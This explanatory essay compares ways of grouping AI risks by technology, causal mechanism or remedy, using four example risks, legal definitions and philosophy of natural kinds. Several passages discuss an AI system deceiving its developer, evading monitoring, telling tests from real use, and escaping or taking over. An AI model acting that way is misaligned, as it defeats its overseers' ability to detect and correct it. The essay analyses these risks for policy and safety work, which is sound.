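# Grouping AI risks by technology, by causal mechanism or by remedy

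## What a grouping of risks is for, and three ways to make one

People who study or regulate the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) usually sort them into groups. A published scheme that sorts them into named categories is called a taxonomy. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) reports that at least 74 taxonomies of AI risk existed by July 2026, citing the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of such schemes. Each taxonomy uses a grouping principle, which is a rule for which risks belong together.

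Grouping by technology puts together risks that the same kind of system produces or carries. Grouping by causal mechanism puts together risks that lead to harm in the same way, through the same parts and steps. Grouping by remedy puts together risks that the same measures would make less likely or less severe. A remedy can be technical, such as a filter on a chatbot's answers, but it can also be a law or a stock of vaccine.

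### From a source of danger to a harm

In safety work, risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. The European Union's AI Act uses the same definition (*AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance*, 2026). To estimate either quantity, an analyst needs an account of how the harm would come about. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) describe that account as a chain of causes from a hazard, the source of danger, to a harm, the damage people suffer. A well-made chain includes the hazard, the conditions that must already hold, the intermediate events in causal order, and the points where an existing safeguard may work or fail.

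*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) gives a biological example. A developer builds and releases an AI tool for biological design. A malicious person uses it to help design a dangerous agent, then produces and releases the agent, and people fall ill and die. The tool is the hazard, the release is the event and the deaths are the harm. The tool's abilities are not themselves the risk, as Touzet and colleagues insist, because a high score on a test of biological knowledge does not show who would use the model, against whom, or by what route.

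The chain starts with the technology and ends with the harm domain, which is the area of life where the damage appears, such as privacy, health or elections. The causal mechanism connects the two. Remedies can act at any point along the chain, each on a particular link. Engineers often draw this as a "bow-tie", with one critical event in the middle, its causes fanning out to the left and its consequences to the right. Barriers that prevent the event go on the left, and barriers that reduce its consequences go on the right. Touzet and colleagues draw a bow-tie for the event of people losing control of a powerful AI agent. They put tools for inspecting how the model works inside and limits on the agent's computing power on the left. They put an internationally coordinated shutdown and a response plan prepared in advance on the right.

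The same incident can be grouped with very different cases depending on whether one sorts by technology, harm domain or remedy. In 2025 an AI weapons detector at a high school in the Baltimore area mistook a student's bag of chips for a firearm, and armed police handcuffed the student. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) code the harm as a loss of rights and freedoms and the failure as ordinary unreliability. But they trace the severity to the school's procedure, which didn't require anyone to confirm the alarm before armed officers responded. The case belongs with other image-recognition errors when sorted by technology, and with wrongful detentions that involve no computer when sorted by harm domain. When sorted by remedy, it belongs most closely with alarms of any kind that bring armed police without anyone checking them first.

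Many taxonomies mix these points together. Galdon Clavell and colleagues, who audit AI systems, criticize catalogues that list "dataset bias", "discriminatory outcomes" and "lack of team diversity" side by side, which they class as a mechanism, a harm and a root cause respectively. An auditor working from such a list cannot tell which items to measure and which to fix.

Specialists also disagree about where the chain begins. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) gives high voltage and disease-causing agents as examples of hazards. Chin treats the AI model's capability as the hazard, and concedes that the choice is partly subjective. A pathogen designed with AI and one designed without it have the same source if the hazard is the pathogen, but different sources if the hazard is the model. In the second case, grouping by technology separates them at the first step.

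### What people use groups for

One purpose of grouping risks is that what is learned about one should hold for the others, so that nobody has to study each from scratch. Galdon Clavell and colleagues build this into their rule for drawing categories. They split a category when assessing it would take two test methods, and merge two categories that auditors would always test together. Even so, not every finding applies across a whole category. Their category for leaks of personal data includes models that reveal what a user typed in and models that recite what they memorised in training. A model gets the worst severity rating for revealing user input when it leaks in 60% of trials, but for reciting training data the threshold is 30%, because people whose data was in the training set don't know about the exposure.

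People also use groups to divide money and attention. Chin notes that the leading AI companies generally test their models for dangerous capabilities, and that their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, has settled on three domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; advanced cyber threats; and advanced autonomous behaviour. A danger that fits one of these domains has people and tests assigned to it. Chin finds risk management less mature for risks that arise further from the developer.

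The third job is to settle who is responsible and what a law covers, and a loose grouping does more harm here. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out that several taxonomies can coexist because people use them to answer different questions, but conflicting legal definitions cause real friction because they determine obligations. Under the EU's AI Act, the category of harm sets the deadline for reporting a serious incident: two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death, and fifteen otherwise. Under California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, an incident can be reportable even if nobody was hurt. One example is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The EU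 definition rests mainly on harm that has already happened, so the same deception could be reportable under SB 53 but not under the AI Act.

### Four tests for a grouping

Whether a grouping is a good one depends on the job, but four tests apply widely.

*Do the members respond to the same remedies?* Jiao and colleagues collected 1,331 reported incidents involving AI and children. "AI harm to children" is a useful heading for counting these incidents but a poor one for choosing a remedy, because the decisive control differs from case to case. The researchers compared the weapons detector with two other cases. In Almendralejo, Spain, students used a commercial app to make fake nude images of classmates. Elsewhere, a fourteen-year-old died by suicide after months of attachment to a companion chatbot. In the Spanish case, the decisive control is a limit on what the image tool will produce. The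 girls in the images never used the app, so checks on the user would not have protected them. In the chatbot case, the decisive control lies in the design of long conversations, and a filter that checks one message at a time could miss the danger entirely. For the weapons detector, it lies with the school.

A group can leave out risks that should be in it. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. In the statute, archived in AGORA as *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may come to pose significant catastrophic risk. The legislature deliberately chose the boundary to spare small firms, but it could exclude dangerous models.

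One test of a grouping is whether two people apply it alike. Researchers check this by having two coders label the same cases independently and computing a score on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. On a sample of 150 incidents, the coders in Jiao and colleagues' study scored 0.73 for the category of harm and 0.67 for the failure behind it. By the usual convention, firm conclusions need more than 0.80, and scores between 0.67 and 0.80 support only tentative ones. The coders disagreed most over questions like whether a use was malicious or merely improper. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which covers 1,901 incidents, reports higher scores with a similar gap: 0.88 to 0.90 for the type of risk, but 0.73 to 0.80 for whether the harm arose in the system's capabilities, in its dealings with people or in its wider effects on society. Coders agreed less about the origin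 even though they had only three origins to choose from, compared with 24 types of risk. A likely reason is that news reports describe what happened and leave the coder to infer why. If so, grouping by causal mechanism is harder to apply consistently.

One test of a grouping is whether it survives technical change. Sidhu and colleagues give the example of a taxonomy organised by AI method and written before the transformer, the design behind today's language models. It would now put most incidents under "other". California's legislators anticipated the same problem in SB 53, which requires a state department to recommend updates to the law's main definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after that.

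A grouping that does well on one test can do badly on another. A threshold in computing operations leaves little room for interpretation once the figure is known, but it goes out of date quickly. "Harm that someone intended" should outlast any particular technology, but it is the kind of label coders disagree about.

### Four example risks and two ways to sort them

Four risks make the differences between the principles easier to see. In each of them, assume that the harm is large.

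| | Risk | Does an AI system play a part? | Who intends the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Someone engineers a pathogen with AI help and releases it | Yes | A person |
| B | Someone engineers a pathogen without AI and releases it | No | A person |
| C | An AI system deceives its developer and acts against the developer's intent | Yes | The AI system |
| D | Someone attacks infrastructure, such as a power grid, with AI-assisted hacking | Yes | A person |

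Each of the four has some evidence behind it, though the evidence differs. On A, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, records that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. B has a partial precedent in the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people in the United States and infected seventeen others. The attacker had expert skills and advanced equipment, but no modern AI. On C, the same report, published in February 2026, found that systems of that time lacked the capabilities to escape human control, but that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. D is the closest to everyday experience. Criminal groups and state-linked attackers were already using general-purpose AI in their operations,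 and Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, had shown that code alone can wreck industrial machinery.

Sorting the four by technology puts A, C and D together because each involves an AI system. B is left by itself, although it could end in the same epidemic as A. SB 53 draws roughly this line. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with biological weapons, cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and models that evade their developer's control. It doesn't cover a pathogen made without AI, however deadly.

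Grouping by who intends the harm gives {A, B, D} and {C}. B rejoins A because a person means to do damage in both, while in C any intent belongs to the machine. Chin's profiles of AI risks support this split for the three risks that involve AI. Weapons and cyberattacks match on six of seven features, including intent, while a sudden loss of control differs from both in that the AI itself is the actor. But intent is only one feature of a causal mechanism. Grouping by how the damage spreads would instead pair A with B, since both spread by infection, and separate D from them.

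*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) uses intent and responsibility to define three of Google DeepMind's four areas of AI risk. Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system, against the developer's intent. Misalignment is harm that an AI system knowingly causes and that its developer did not intend. Structural risk is harm that arises from how many people, organisations or AI systems interact, so that changing any one of them would not have prevented it.

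A and D are therefore misuse, and C is misalignment. A system produces harmful output "knowingly", in the broad sense used here, if the reason for that output lies in the system or its training rather than in an outside fact it had no way to know. It doesn't need anything like a conscious plan. An assistant that jokes about death because it doesn't know the user is at a funeral has made a mistake and is not misaligned. B fits none of the three terms because it involves no AI system, even though its author may have the same purpose as the person in A. None of the four examples is a structural risk. An example would be an economy in which firm after firm replaces its workers with AI until most people can no longer earn a living, and no single firm could have changed the outcome by holding back.

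Sorting A, B, C and D by the measures that would reduce them gives a third answer, different from both of these.

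## Grouping by shared technology

Conferences, safety teams and laws with "AI" in their names group risks by technology. So do some AI developers. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a leading developer, sets out to map the risks of powerful AI and begin a "battle plan" against them. A single plan makes sense if the risks share something that a remedy can act on.

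### What AI systems share

Training a leading model takes a large number of advanced chips and produces a file of numbers, called the weights, that holds what the model has learned. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model, while everyone else has to go through the developer. Governments and companies can try to control both the chips and the weights. Chips are physical goods, and making the most advanced ones requires machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, sells. Developers can keep the weights on guarded servers. Few developers can pay for the largest training runs, so a regulator would have only a few to oversee.

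Know-how is much less concentrated. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that many organisations already publish their complete code, data and training methods. They add that the cost of training a leading model, though high, is insignificant to a state or a well-funded organisation.

The systems also have properties in common. *A Survey of the Potential Long-Term Impacts of AI* treats AI as a potential general-purpose technology, meaning one that is very widely used, prompts further inventions and has a lot of room to improve. A missing safeguard in a general model can therefore matter in many uses at once. Developers also struggle to tell from a model's weights why it gave a particular answer. Copying the weights costs almost nothing, so a single theft can give thousands of people the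 same model.

AI systems have these properties to different degrees. A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous but does only one thing, and AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, is highly capable but narrow. The essay *Keep the Future Human* counts both among the least problematic systems. It attributes the danger to the combination of autonomy, generality and high capability, and argues against building systems that have all three. If that is right, "AI" is too broad a category even when grouping risks by technology.

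The remaining argument for grouping by technology is shared expertise. People who test whether a model will help with a pathogen, deceive its developer or break into a network need some of the same skills, such as drawing out abilities that the model doesn't show at first or examining how it works inside. But the pathogen test also needs a biologist, and the network test needs a security specialist.

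### How one control reaches several risks

Suppose a government requires a licence to train any model above a set amount of computing power, a type of threshold some laws already use. Training at that scale takes many chips, usually in large data centres, so the government has a good chance of finding out who is doing it. It turns down some applicants and imposes conditions on the others, such as tests for dangerous abilities, protection of the weights and monitoring of customers. Fewer organisations then have the most capable models, and the government knows which organisations have them.

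This affects all the example risks except B, the pathogen made without AI. The person in A, who wants help with a pathogen, has fewer models to ask, and the developers of those models have had to add safeguards. The hacker in D faces the same limits. In C, fewer systems are capable enough to deceive a developer, and the developers who have such systems must look for deception. Nobody had to predict which of these dangers would come first. A control on a shared input can also reduce a danger that nobody has thought of yet, if the danger depends on that input.

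The control stops working when a harm no longer needs the controlled input, and technical progress keeps bringing that point closer. Narayanan and Kapoor note that better algorithms and cheaper hardware continually lower the barrier to building capable models. If the computing power needed for a given ability halved every year, a developer could match a model that takes 10^26 operations today with about 3 × 10^24 in five years, one thirty-second as many. The new model would fall below a threshold that stayed at 10^26. The government could lower the threshold, but it would have to watch many more people, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the necessary measures to become more and more draconian.

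Releasing the weights has a more sudden effect, because the developer can't recall them, and users can run the model without the developer's monitoring or retrain it to stop refusing requests. Running a model also takes far less computing power than training it. In *Locked Down* (2026), Anton Leicht expects that, without intervention, today's frontier risks will eventually come from open models on consumer hardware. If he is right, control at the source delays these risks, and how much the delay helps depends on whether anyone uses it to build other defences.

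Some harms did not require a frontier system. A threshold meant for the largest models would probably not have covered the app used to make fake nude images in Almendralejo or the weapons detector at the Baltimore-area school.

Control of inputs can also make other AI risks worse. If a few companies supply the models behind most applications, a weakness in one model becomes a weakness in every product that uses it. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this with the worms that spread through computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. They also warn that only researchers inside those companies would have the deep access that safety research needs. Many lists of AI risks include concentration of power, so a measure that reduces A, C and D may increase another risk in the same group.

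### The dispute over whether "AI risk" is one subject

Members of the effective altruism movement try to work out which causes, or "cause areas", are where money and effort do the most good. Peter Hurford and Tee Barnett (2017) compared the answers of 184 people who took the movement's survey in both 2015 and 2017. For each cause, they counted the people who had moved it to the top or near the top of their priorities and subtracted the number who had moved it out of that range. AI gained a net 29 people and "non-AI far future" gained 14.

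A commenter on the survey rejected both labels, arguing that AI as a whole isn't a cause area. The commenter said the problem of controlling AI systems is one, because people can make progress on it, as they can on climate change or pandemics. The commenter also argued that there will be no "non-AI far future", because AI will affect nearly every part of the future, and preferred to think of AI as a lever on how the long term turns out. This objection is based on what people can do about a problem, so it is already close to grouping by remedy.

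Later lists of AI problems strengthen the case that problems involving the same technology can need different remedies. The philosopher William MacAskill, in *Effective Altruism in the Age of AGI* (2025), urges effective altruists to look beyond traditional AI safety to the welfare of AI systems, their character, their power to persuade, the concentration of power among people, and the governance of space. A rule about who may claim resources in space, for example, would do little to protect voters from persuasive chatbots.

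An even wider group creates a budgeting problem. The philosopher Hayley Clatterbuck considers what happens when funders group AI with other existential risks, which are threats to humanity's survival or long-term prospects. If the group's total budget stays fixed, every extra dollar for AI risk comes out of work to reduce the others, such as nuclear war.

In an online exchange around 2020, Matthew Barnett proposed limiting the term "AI risk" to technical accidents. He feared that if it also covered deliberate harm and philosophical mistakes, outsiders would assume that all work on "AI risk" was equally worthwhile, and machine-learning researchers would associate serious work with films about killer robots. Similarly, he wouldn't want people to stretch "biorisk" to include the loss of biodiversity.

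Wei Dai disagreed, partly because the earliest considered use that Dai could find, by Luke Muehlhauser, defined AI risk as the risk of extinction caused by AI, with no restriction to accidents. Dai also doubted that anyone could separate technical failures from human acts. For example, an AI system might persuade people with a bad moral argument, which is partly a technical failure, and those people might then order it to do something terrible, which is a human act. Dai added that the narrow term would mislead outsiders too, because technical accidents aren't all equally worth working on. Barnett came to agree with most of this, mainly because of the term's history, but still worried about how others would use the wider term.

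Under Barnett's original definition, only C counts as an AI risk. Under Dai's, A, C and D all count if they are severe enough to threaten humanity's survival or prospects. Dai's persuasion example is the better argument, because it describes a harm that nobody would be responsible for under a strict division. In the discussion of *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, AI researcher David Krueger gives another reason to distrust the narrow term. Krueger thinks "structural risk" often describes reality better, and that talk of accidents leads people to believe developers only need to be more careful.

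### Do people who study the same technology study the same problems?

Two research communities study the harms of AI. AI ethics focuses on injustice and existing harms, such as discrimination by automated decisions. AI safety focuses on the risks of increasingly capable systems, including failures, misuse and loss of control. If a shared technology meant shared problems, the two communities' work should overlap heavily.

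Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, measured the overlap between AI ethics and AI safety in 3,555 papers retrieved up to July 2025. The 1,775 ethics papers came from that field's two main conferences. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh assembled the 1,780 safety papers from an earlier collection and the output of 35 laboratories and individual researchers. They drew up 60 narrow categories of risk for ethics and 56 for safety. One author then sorted all the papers by title and abstract, first using the categories for each paper's own field and then using both sets.

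They found seven areas of risk that both fields address, including systems that nobody can explain, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance and malicious use. But researchers in the two fields often studied different questions within the same area. When a deployed system receives data unlike its training data, safety researchers ask whether its performance drops, while ethics researchers ask whether it becomes less fair. On models with open weights, safety researchers mostly study misuse and ethics researchers study accountability. Other topics were studied almost entirely by one field. For example, ethics researchers studied the lack of any way to appeal an automated decision, and safety researchers studied collusion between AI agents.

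Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model score each paper from 1 to 4 on how directly it engages with the other field and on how far it combines the two fields' concerns. They classed 95.4% of the papers as "disengagement". Only 59 papers scored high on both scales.

The 95.4% doesn't show that the fields have nothing in common or are avoiding each other. Even among the disengaged ethics papers, 17% of the assigned categories came from the safety list, and among the disengaged safety papers, 28% came from the ethics list. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but a low score could also result from ordinary specialisation. Someone who writes about hidden triggers in a model's training data may have no reason to discuss hiring discrimination.

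The scores are also somewhat unreliable. When the researchers rated 272 of the papers themselves, their agreement with the language model was only 0.48 on one scale and 0.38 on the other. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own ratings, so the higher figures don't come from independent judgments. No second person checked the sorting into categories of risk.

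The fields meet over values and governance rather than engineering. About 31% of the 59 papers that combine them deal with moral reasoning, such as whose values a system should follow, compared with 10% of the disengaged papers. None of the 59 deals with making models robust against attack, a subject of 20% of the disengaged papers. Anyone who groups risks by technology would expect the fields to meet over engineering instead, since that is what the systems most plainly share.

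One good argument in the study for keeping the risks together is that remedies for different harms often have to work inside the same model, where they can interfere with each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite evidence that methods for reducing toxic language can bias a model against marginalised groups, and a proof that learning that is both private and robust is harder than learning that is only one of the two. A team that fixes one problem can therefore worsen another it doesn't know about.

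### "AI as normal technology" and general resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor would group many of these risks with older ones that don't involve AI. They use "normal technology" to mean that AI will spread through society gradually and under human control, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. Their argument doesn't cover military AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing, in which an attacker tricks someone into giving away a password. The attacker collects public information about a company's employees, picks a target and asks a model for a persuasive email. The model has no information showing whether the email is for marketing or fraud, because only the attacker knows how the steps fit together. Training the model to refuse would either block honest users or miss the attack. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want the main defences to act later in the attack, through email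 filters, browser warnings, secure operating systems and staff training. People built these defences to stop human attackers, and the defences work no matter who or what wrote the email.

The same reasoning puts A and B together. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that bioweapons are a real danger and that terrorists will probably find some use for language models. But they would not call bioterrorism an AI risk for that reason, just as they would not call it an internet risk because information about bioweapons is online. Restricting access to dangerous materials and equipment works against both kinds of attacker. They extend the argument to C, because a power grid better protected against hackers is also harder for a misaligned AI system to damage.

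Narayanan and Kapoor call their general strategy resilience, which means preparing in advance so that shocks do less harm. Much of it would be useful however AI develops, including a stronger free press, more technical expertise in government, early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers. They also cautiously recommend promoting competition and open models, which would help if AI is a normal technology, but they concede that this could make a superintelligent system harder to control. A government that puts A, C and D in one group still has to decide whether to promote open models, because open release might give defenders better tools against D while making C harder to contain.

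The argument about bioweapons shows that A and B share a remedy, but not that AI leaves the size of the danger unchanged. Suppose controls on materials stop 99 of every 100 attempts. Ten attempts would then produce 0.1 successful attacks on average, and a hundred would produce one. If AI help raises the number of capable attackers, safeguards on the model are worth having as well as the controls on materials. On hacking, Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restricting AI tools unless the balance between attackers and defenders changes. In 2025 they judged that it favoured defenders.

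Critics have mostly focused on other parts of the essay. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that gradual effects don't prove AI is like earlier technologies, but it accepts that the essay's policy conclusions may be correct for nearly the opposite reason. Because AI is not normal, it argues, slowing defensive uses while adversaries improve their attacks would be especially dangerous. People can evidently agree on some remedies while disagreeing about what kind of technology AI is.

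A reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal where legal scholars discuss recent work, thinks the argument doesn't extend to laws about harms that generative AI is causing now, such as deepfakes and lost jobs. Deepfakes are hard to address with defences further along the chain, because by the time a school or website finds a fake nude image, the girl in it has already suffered some of the harm.

The Berkman Klein Center's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) introduces a follow-up essay by Narayanan and Kapoor. Stephen Downes, who disagrees with the essay, summarises its objections to extraordinary measures, which are that they act on harms people only anticipate, restrict people who aren't directly responsible, and bypass the normal processes of government. The objection about responsibility fits computing controls well, since a licence rule meant to stop a few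 people burdens everyone who trains a large model. The objection about anticipated harm is weaker for an engineered pandemic, because a great many people could die while governments wait for proof.

Grouping by technology works when an effective remedy acts on the technology itself, whether on the chips, the weights, the training, or what a tool will produce. C fits best, because a developer can examine and retrain a deceptive system. The images in Almendralejo also fit, although the tool was far less advanced than frontier systems. The engineered pathogens fit only partly. Safeguards on a model can hinder the person in A, but a company that makes DNA to order can stop both A and B by screening each sequence for danger, without knowing whether the customer used AI.

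## Grouping by shared causal mechanism

Screening DNA orders works against both A and B because both attackers probably have to take the same step. Grouping by causal mechanism generalises from cases like this. If two risks lead to harm through the same parts and steps, findings about one should hold for the other, and a remedy that blocks one should block the other.

### Why a shared mechanism makes a category useful

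Philosophers of science ask which categories are "natural kinds", meaning that they follow divisions in nature, and which reflect only human habits of sorting. Natural kinds support predictions. Someone who has melted one sample of pure gold at 1,064 °C can expect the next to melt at the same temperature. In *Natural Kindness*, Slater (2014) borrows an example of a coincidence that doesn't support predictions, a roulette wheel that lands on red fifty times in a row. Anyone who knows the wheel is fair has no reason to expect red on the next spin.

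Gold is an easy case because every sample has the same atomic number. Living things vary much more, and a biological category may have no property that all its members share. The philosopher Richard Boyd proposed that many such categories are "homeostatic" (self-regulating) "property clusters". An underlying mechanism keeps a set of properties together, so members tend to share them, though any one member may lack a few. Liver cells, for example, resemble one another because the same type of mechanism maintains each of them.

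The mechanism also gives people a reason to expect similarities that nobody has checked. *Homeostatic Property Cluster Theory without Homeostatic Mechanisms* (Onishi and Serpico, 2021) describes the discovery of tiny gears on the hind legs of a young planthopper, which synchronise the legs when the insect jumps. Biologists could expect to find gears on other young planthoppers, because such a complex feature must have some cause in the insect's genes, development or evolution, and the others share that cause.

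Contagious diseases allow similar predictions. Each infected person can infect others, so cases multiply at first, then decline once enough people are immune. A health agency can expect this pattern from a new contagious pathogen before it has much data, whoever made the pathogen. The incidents under the heading "AI harm to children" share no comparable process, so we can't use a false alarm from a weapons detector to predict how a companion chatbot affects a lonely teenager.

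Carl Craver, in *Mechanisms and natural kinds* (2009), examines the rule for revising categories that follows from Boyd's account. Under this rule, researchers split a category if it turns out to have two mechanisms behind it, and merge two categories if they turn out to have the same one. Onishi and Serpico explain that in psychiatry the rule would divide schizophrenia if researchers found two mechanisms behind it, and would unite major and minor depression if they found only one behind both. The new categories should serve prediction, prevention and treatment better than the old ones.

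### Where a mechanism starts and stops

Craver doubts that this rule can settle disputes about categories, because people rely partly on convention to decide which mechanism defines a category, whether two mechanisms are of the same type, and where one mechanism ends and another begins.

Whether two risks share a mechanism depends on where the mechanism's boundaries are drawn. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science*, most philosophers in this field hold that a mechanism is always the mechanism of a particular phenomenon and includes whatever is relevant to it. An explanation of how the attacker in A learned to make a pathogen has to include the AI model, but an explanation of how the pathogen travelled from one city to the next can leave the model out. A and B have different mechanisms in the first explanation and the same mechanism in the second, so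 the rule groups them together only in the second.

Whether risks share a mechanism also depends on how finely we describe it. Broadly, a virus and a computer worm both copy themselves through a population of vulnerable hosts, and that description would group A and B with some versions of D. A finer description can separate even two pathogens. Anthrax, the pathogen in the 2001 letter attacks, doesn't normally pass from person to person, so isolating patients would do little to contain it. A and B spread in the same way only if both pathogens are contagious.

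Craver argues that counting only the differences that change what a mechanism does would not settle the level of detail, because any detectable difference has some effect and people decide, according to their interests, which effects are too small to matter. Matching mechanisms by the types of their parts doesn't settle it either, since someone then has to decide when two parts are of the same type.

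Finally, grouping AI risks by origin gives different results from grouping them by the process that does the damage, because one origin can lead to several processes and one process can have several origins. In medicine, people can acquire HIV by different routes and develop the same symptoms, while late-stage syphilis can damage the body in different ways. Similarly, a human attacker or a misaligned AI system could cause the same power cut, and one poorly guarded model could help someone develop a pathogen or cause a power cut.

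### Whether categories can do without mechanisms

Slater would drop mechanisms from the definition of a natural kind. A mechanism doesn't guarantee stable properties, since a room with a thermostat will still drift in temperature if the wiring is unreliable. Nor does a mechanism seem necessary, because elementary particles have perfectly stable properties and probably no mechanism that holds those properties together. In Slater's view, prediction depends on the properties reliably occurring together. Similarly, if five friends usually go out together and three of them are at the mall, the other two are probably there as well.

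Grouping AI incidents by features that occur together, without regard to causes, would be convenient because coders agree less about where a harm originated than about what type of harm it was. But Onishi and Serpico object that a stable pattern gives no reason to expect a shared property that nobody has looked for yet, such as the planthopper's gears. Such a pattern also can't explain why solid gold and molten gold are the same substance despite their different properties. The objection is especially strong for catastrophic risks. There have been no AI takeovers in which to look for patterns, so predictions have to come from an account of how a takeover would work.

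Muhammad Ali Khalidi, another philosopher, replaces mechanisms with networks of causes, in which a natural kind is a point with many effects. Onishi and Serpico show that Craver's problems also apply to these networks. For example, one property might produce an effect only in combination with either of two others. A diagram can show this as one point or two, so the number of kinds depends on how someone chose to draw it.

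They conclude that human interests will always play some part in drawing categories, but that this doesn't make one category as good as another. How well a category serves the purpose people choose for it depends on facts about the world. Japanese fishmongers, for example, sell Echizen crab and Matsuba crab at very different prices, though they are the same species and the names show only where boats landed them. That distinction is useful to a cook but for little else, while grouping the crabs by species serves many purposes.

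Craver and two colleagues later came to a similar position, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. They argue that legitimate categories must respect real causes, but that people can describe those causes correctly in several ways, depending on what they need. On this view, the rule about splitting and merging still works, provided that someone first says what the grouping is for.

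### The four risks and the choice of stage

The grouping depends heavily on that first step. An analyst can compare the example risks at any stage of the chain from source to harm, and each stage gives a different grouping.

| Stage compared | Groups | What people can expect within a group |
|---|---|---|
| Who intends the harm | {A, B, D} and {C} | Human attackers may fear punishment, and may change targets when defences improve |
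| Where the skill comes from | {A, D}, {B} and {C} | Attackers who rely on AI models lose time when the models refuse to help |
| How the damage spreads | {A, B} and {C, D} | Contagion needs contact between people, while a network attack needs connected computers |

Each row is useful to somebody. Police can investigate A, B and D by looking for motives, accomplices and suspicious purchases, but none of that helps with C, where the developer has to examine the system itself. A health ministry has good reason to group A and B, because it can prepare vaccines and hospital beds for both. A power grid operator has equally good reason to group C and D, because backups and isolated control systems protect against both kinds of intruder.

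C belongs with D in the last row only if the deceptive AI system does its damage through computer networks. If the system instead persuaded a laboratory to make a pathogen, C would belong with A and B. "Misalignment" describes where a harm comes from but not how people get hurt, so a plan that covers only misalignment leaves out the second part.

All three rows group the risks by causal mechanism, and the rule about splitting and merging doesn't determine which one to use. Every pair of risks differs in at least one row, so an analyst who requires a match at every stage gets four groups of one risk each. Describing the risks as broadly as "something powerful causes great harm" puts all four in one group. To get anything in between, the analyst needs a separate reason for choosing a stage.

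One solution to the problem of choosing a stage is to record several, as the MIT AI Risk Repository's causal taxonomy does with the cause, intent and timing of a harm. That makes a good index, but anyone dividing a budget must still decide which column to group by. Another solution is to choose the stage at which people can do most about the risk. But that groups risks by remedy, and the mechanism only helps to explain why the remedy works.

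### Accidents, misuse and structure

By the late 2010s, people who worked on AI policy commonly divided the risks into accidents and misuse. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) object that both labels focus on the last step before the harm, when a person misuses the system or the system behaves in an unintended way. This tends to lead to remedies that focus on the same step, such as ethical guidelines for engineers, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology and punishment for offenders.

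Zwetsloot and Dafoe add a structural perspective, which looks at how a technology changes people's incentives and circumstances. Their example is the First World War. On one account, which historians still debate, Europe's railways contributed to the war because interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. The railways worked as intended and nobody had to misuse them.

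AI could affect nuclear deterrence in a similar way. A country can deter a nuclear attack as long as enough of its weapons would survive to strike back. If AI helps a rival track its submarines and missiles, the country may fear losing them and escalate first in a crisis, even if it only wants to defend itself. The resulting war might not involve any AI weapons.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguish misuse and accident risks from structural risks by asking what would happen if one person or organisation behaved differently. Misuse and accident risks would fall considerably if one attacker gave up or one engineer took more care, while structural risks would stay about the same. They compare structural risks to an avalanche, where asking why the slope is so steep can be more useful than asking who set it off.

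The difference is one of degree. Suppose ten developers each skip a safety test to keep up with the others, and each has an independent 5% chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. If one developer does the test and removes its own 5% chance, the total falls only to about 37%. With two developers, the same change would cut the total from 9.75% to 5%. Competition causes the risk in both cases, but one developer's choice matters much more when there are only two.

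The answer also depends on whether one asks about a single event or a continuing danger. In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian. Investigators found that the car's vision system, which commentators had first blamed, detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit.

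A single manager who insisted on keeping the brake switched on would probably have prevented this crash. The crash therefore wasn't a structural risk under Google DeepMind's definition, which requires that no single change would have prevented the harm. But the pressure on the engineers would have remained, and could have led to another dangerous shortcut later. Zwetsloot and Dafoe count that pressure as a cause and would reduce it with regulation and legal liability that apply to every company at once. No authority can impose such rules on countries, so there they look to shared norms and institutions.

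### Structure as a perspective

The Uber crash can count as both an accident and a structural failure. In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Sam Clarke and Jess Whittlestone, who draw on the same earlier work, accept this overlap. They treat structure mainly as a way of looking at any risk, including accidents and misuse. On this reading, it makes sense to ask how much incentives contribute to a particular risk, and how much changing them would reduce it compared with other measures, but not what share of existential risk from AI is structural.

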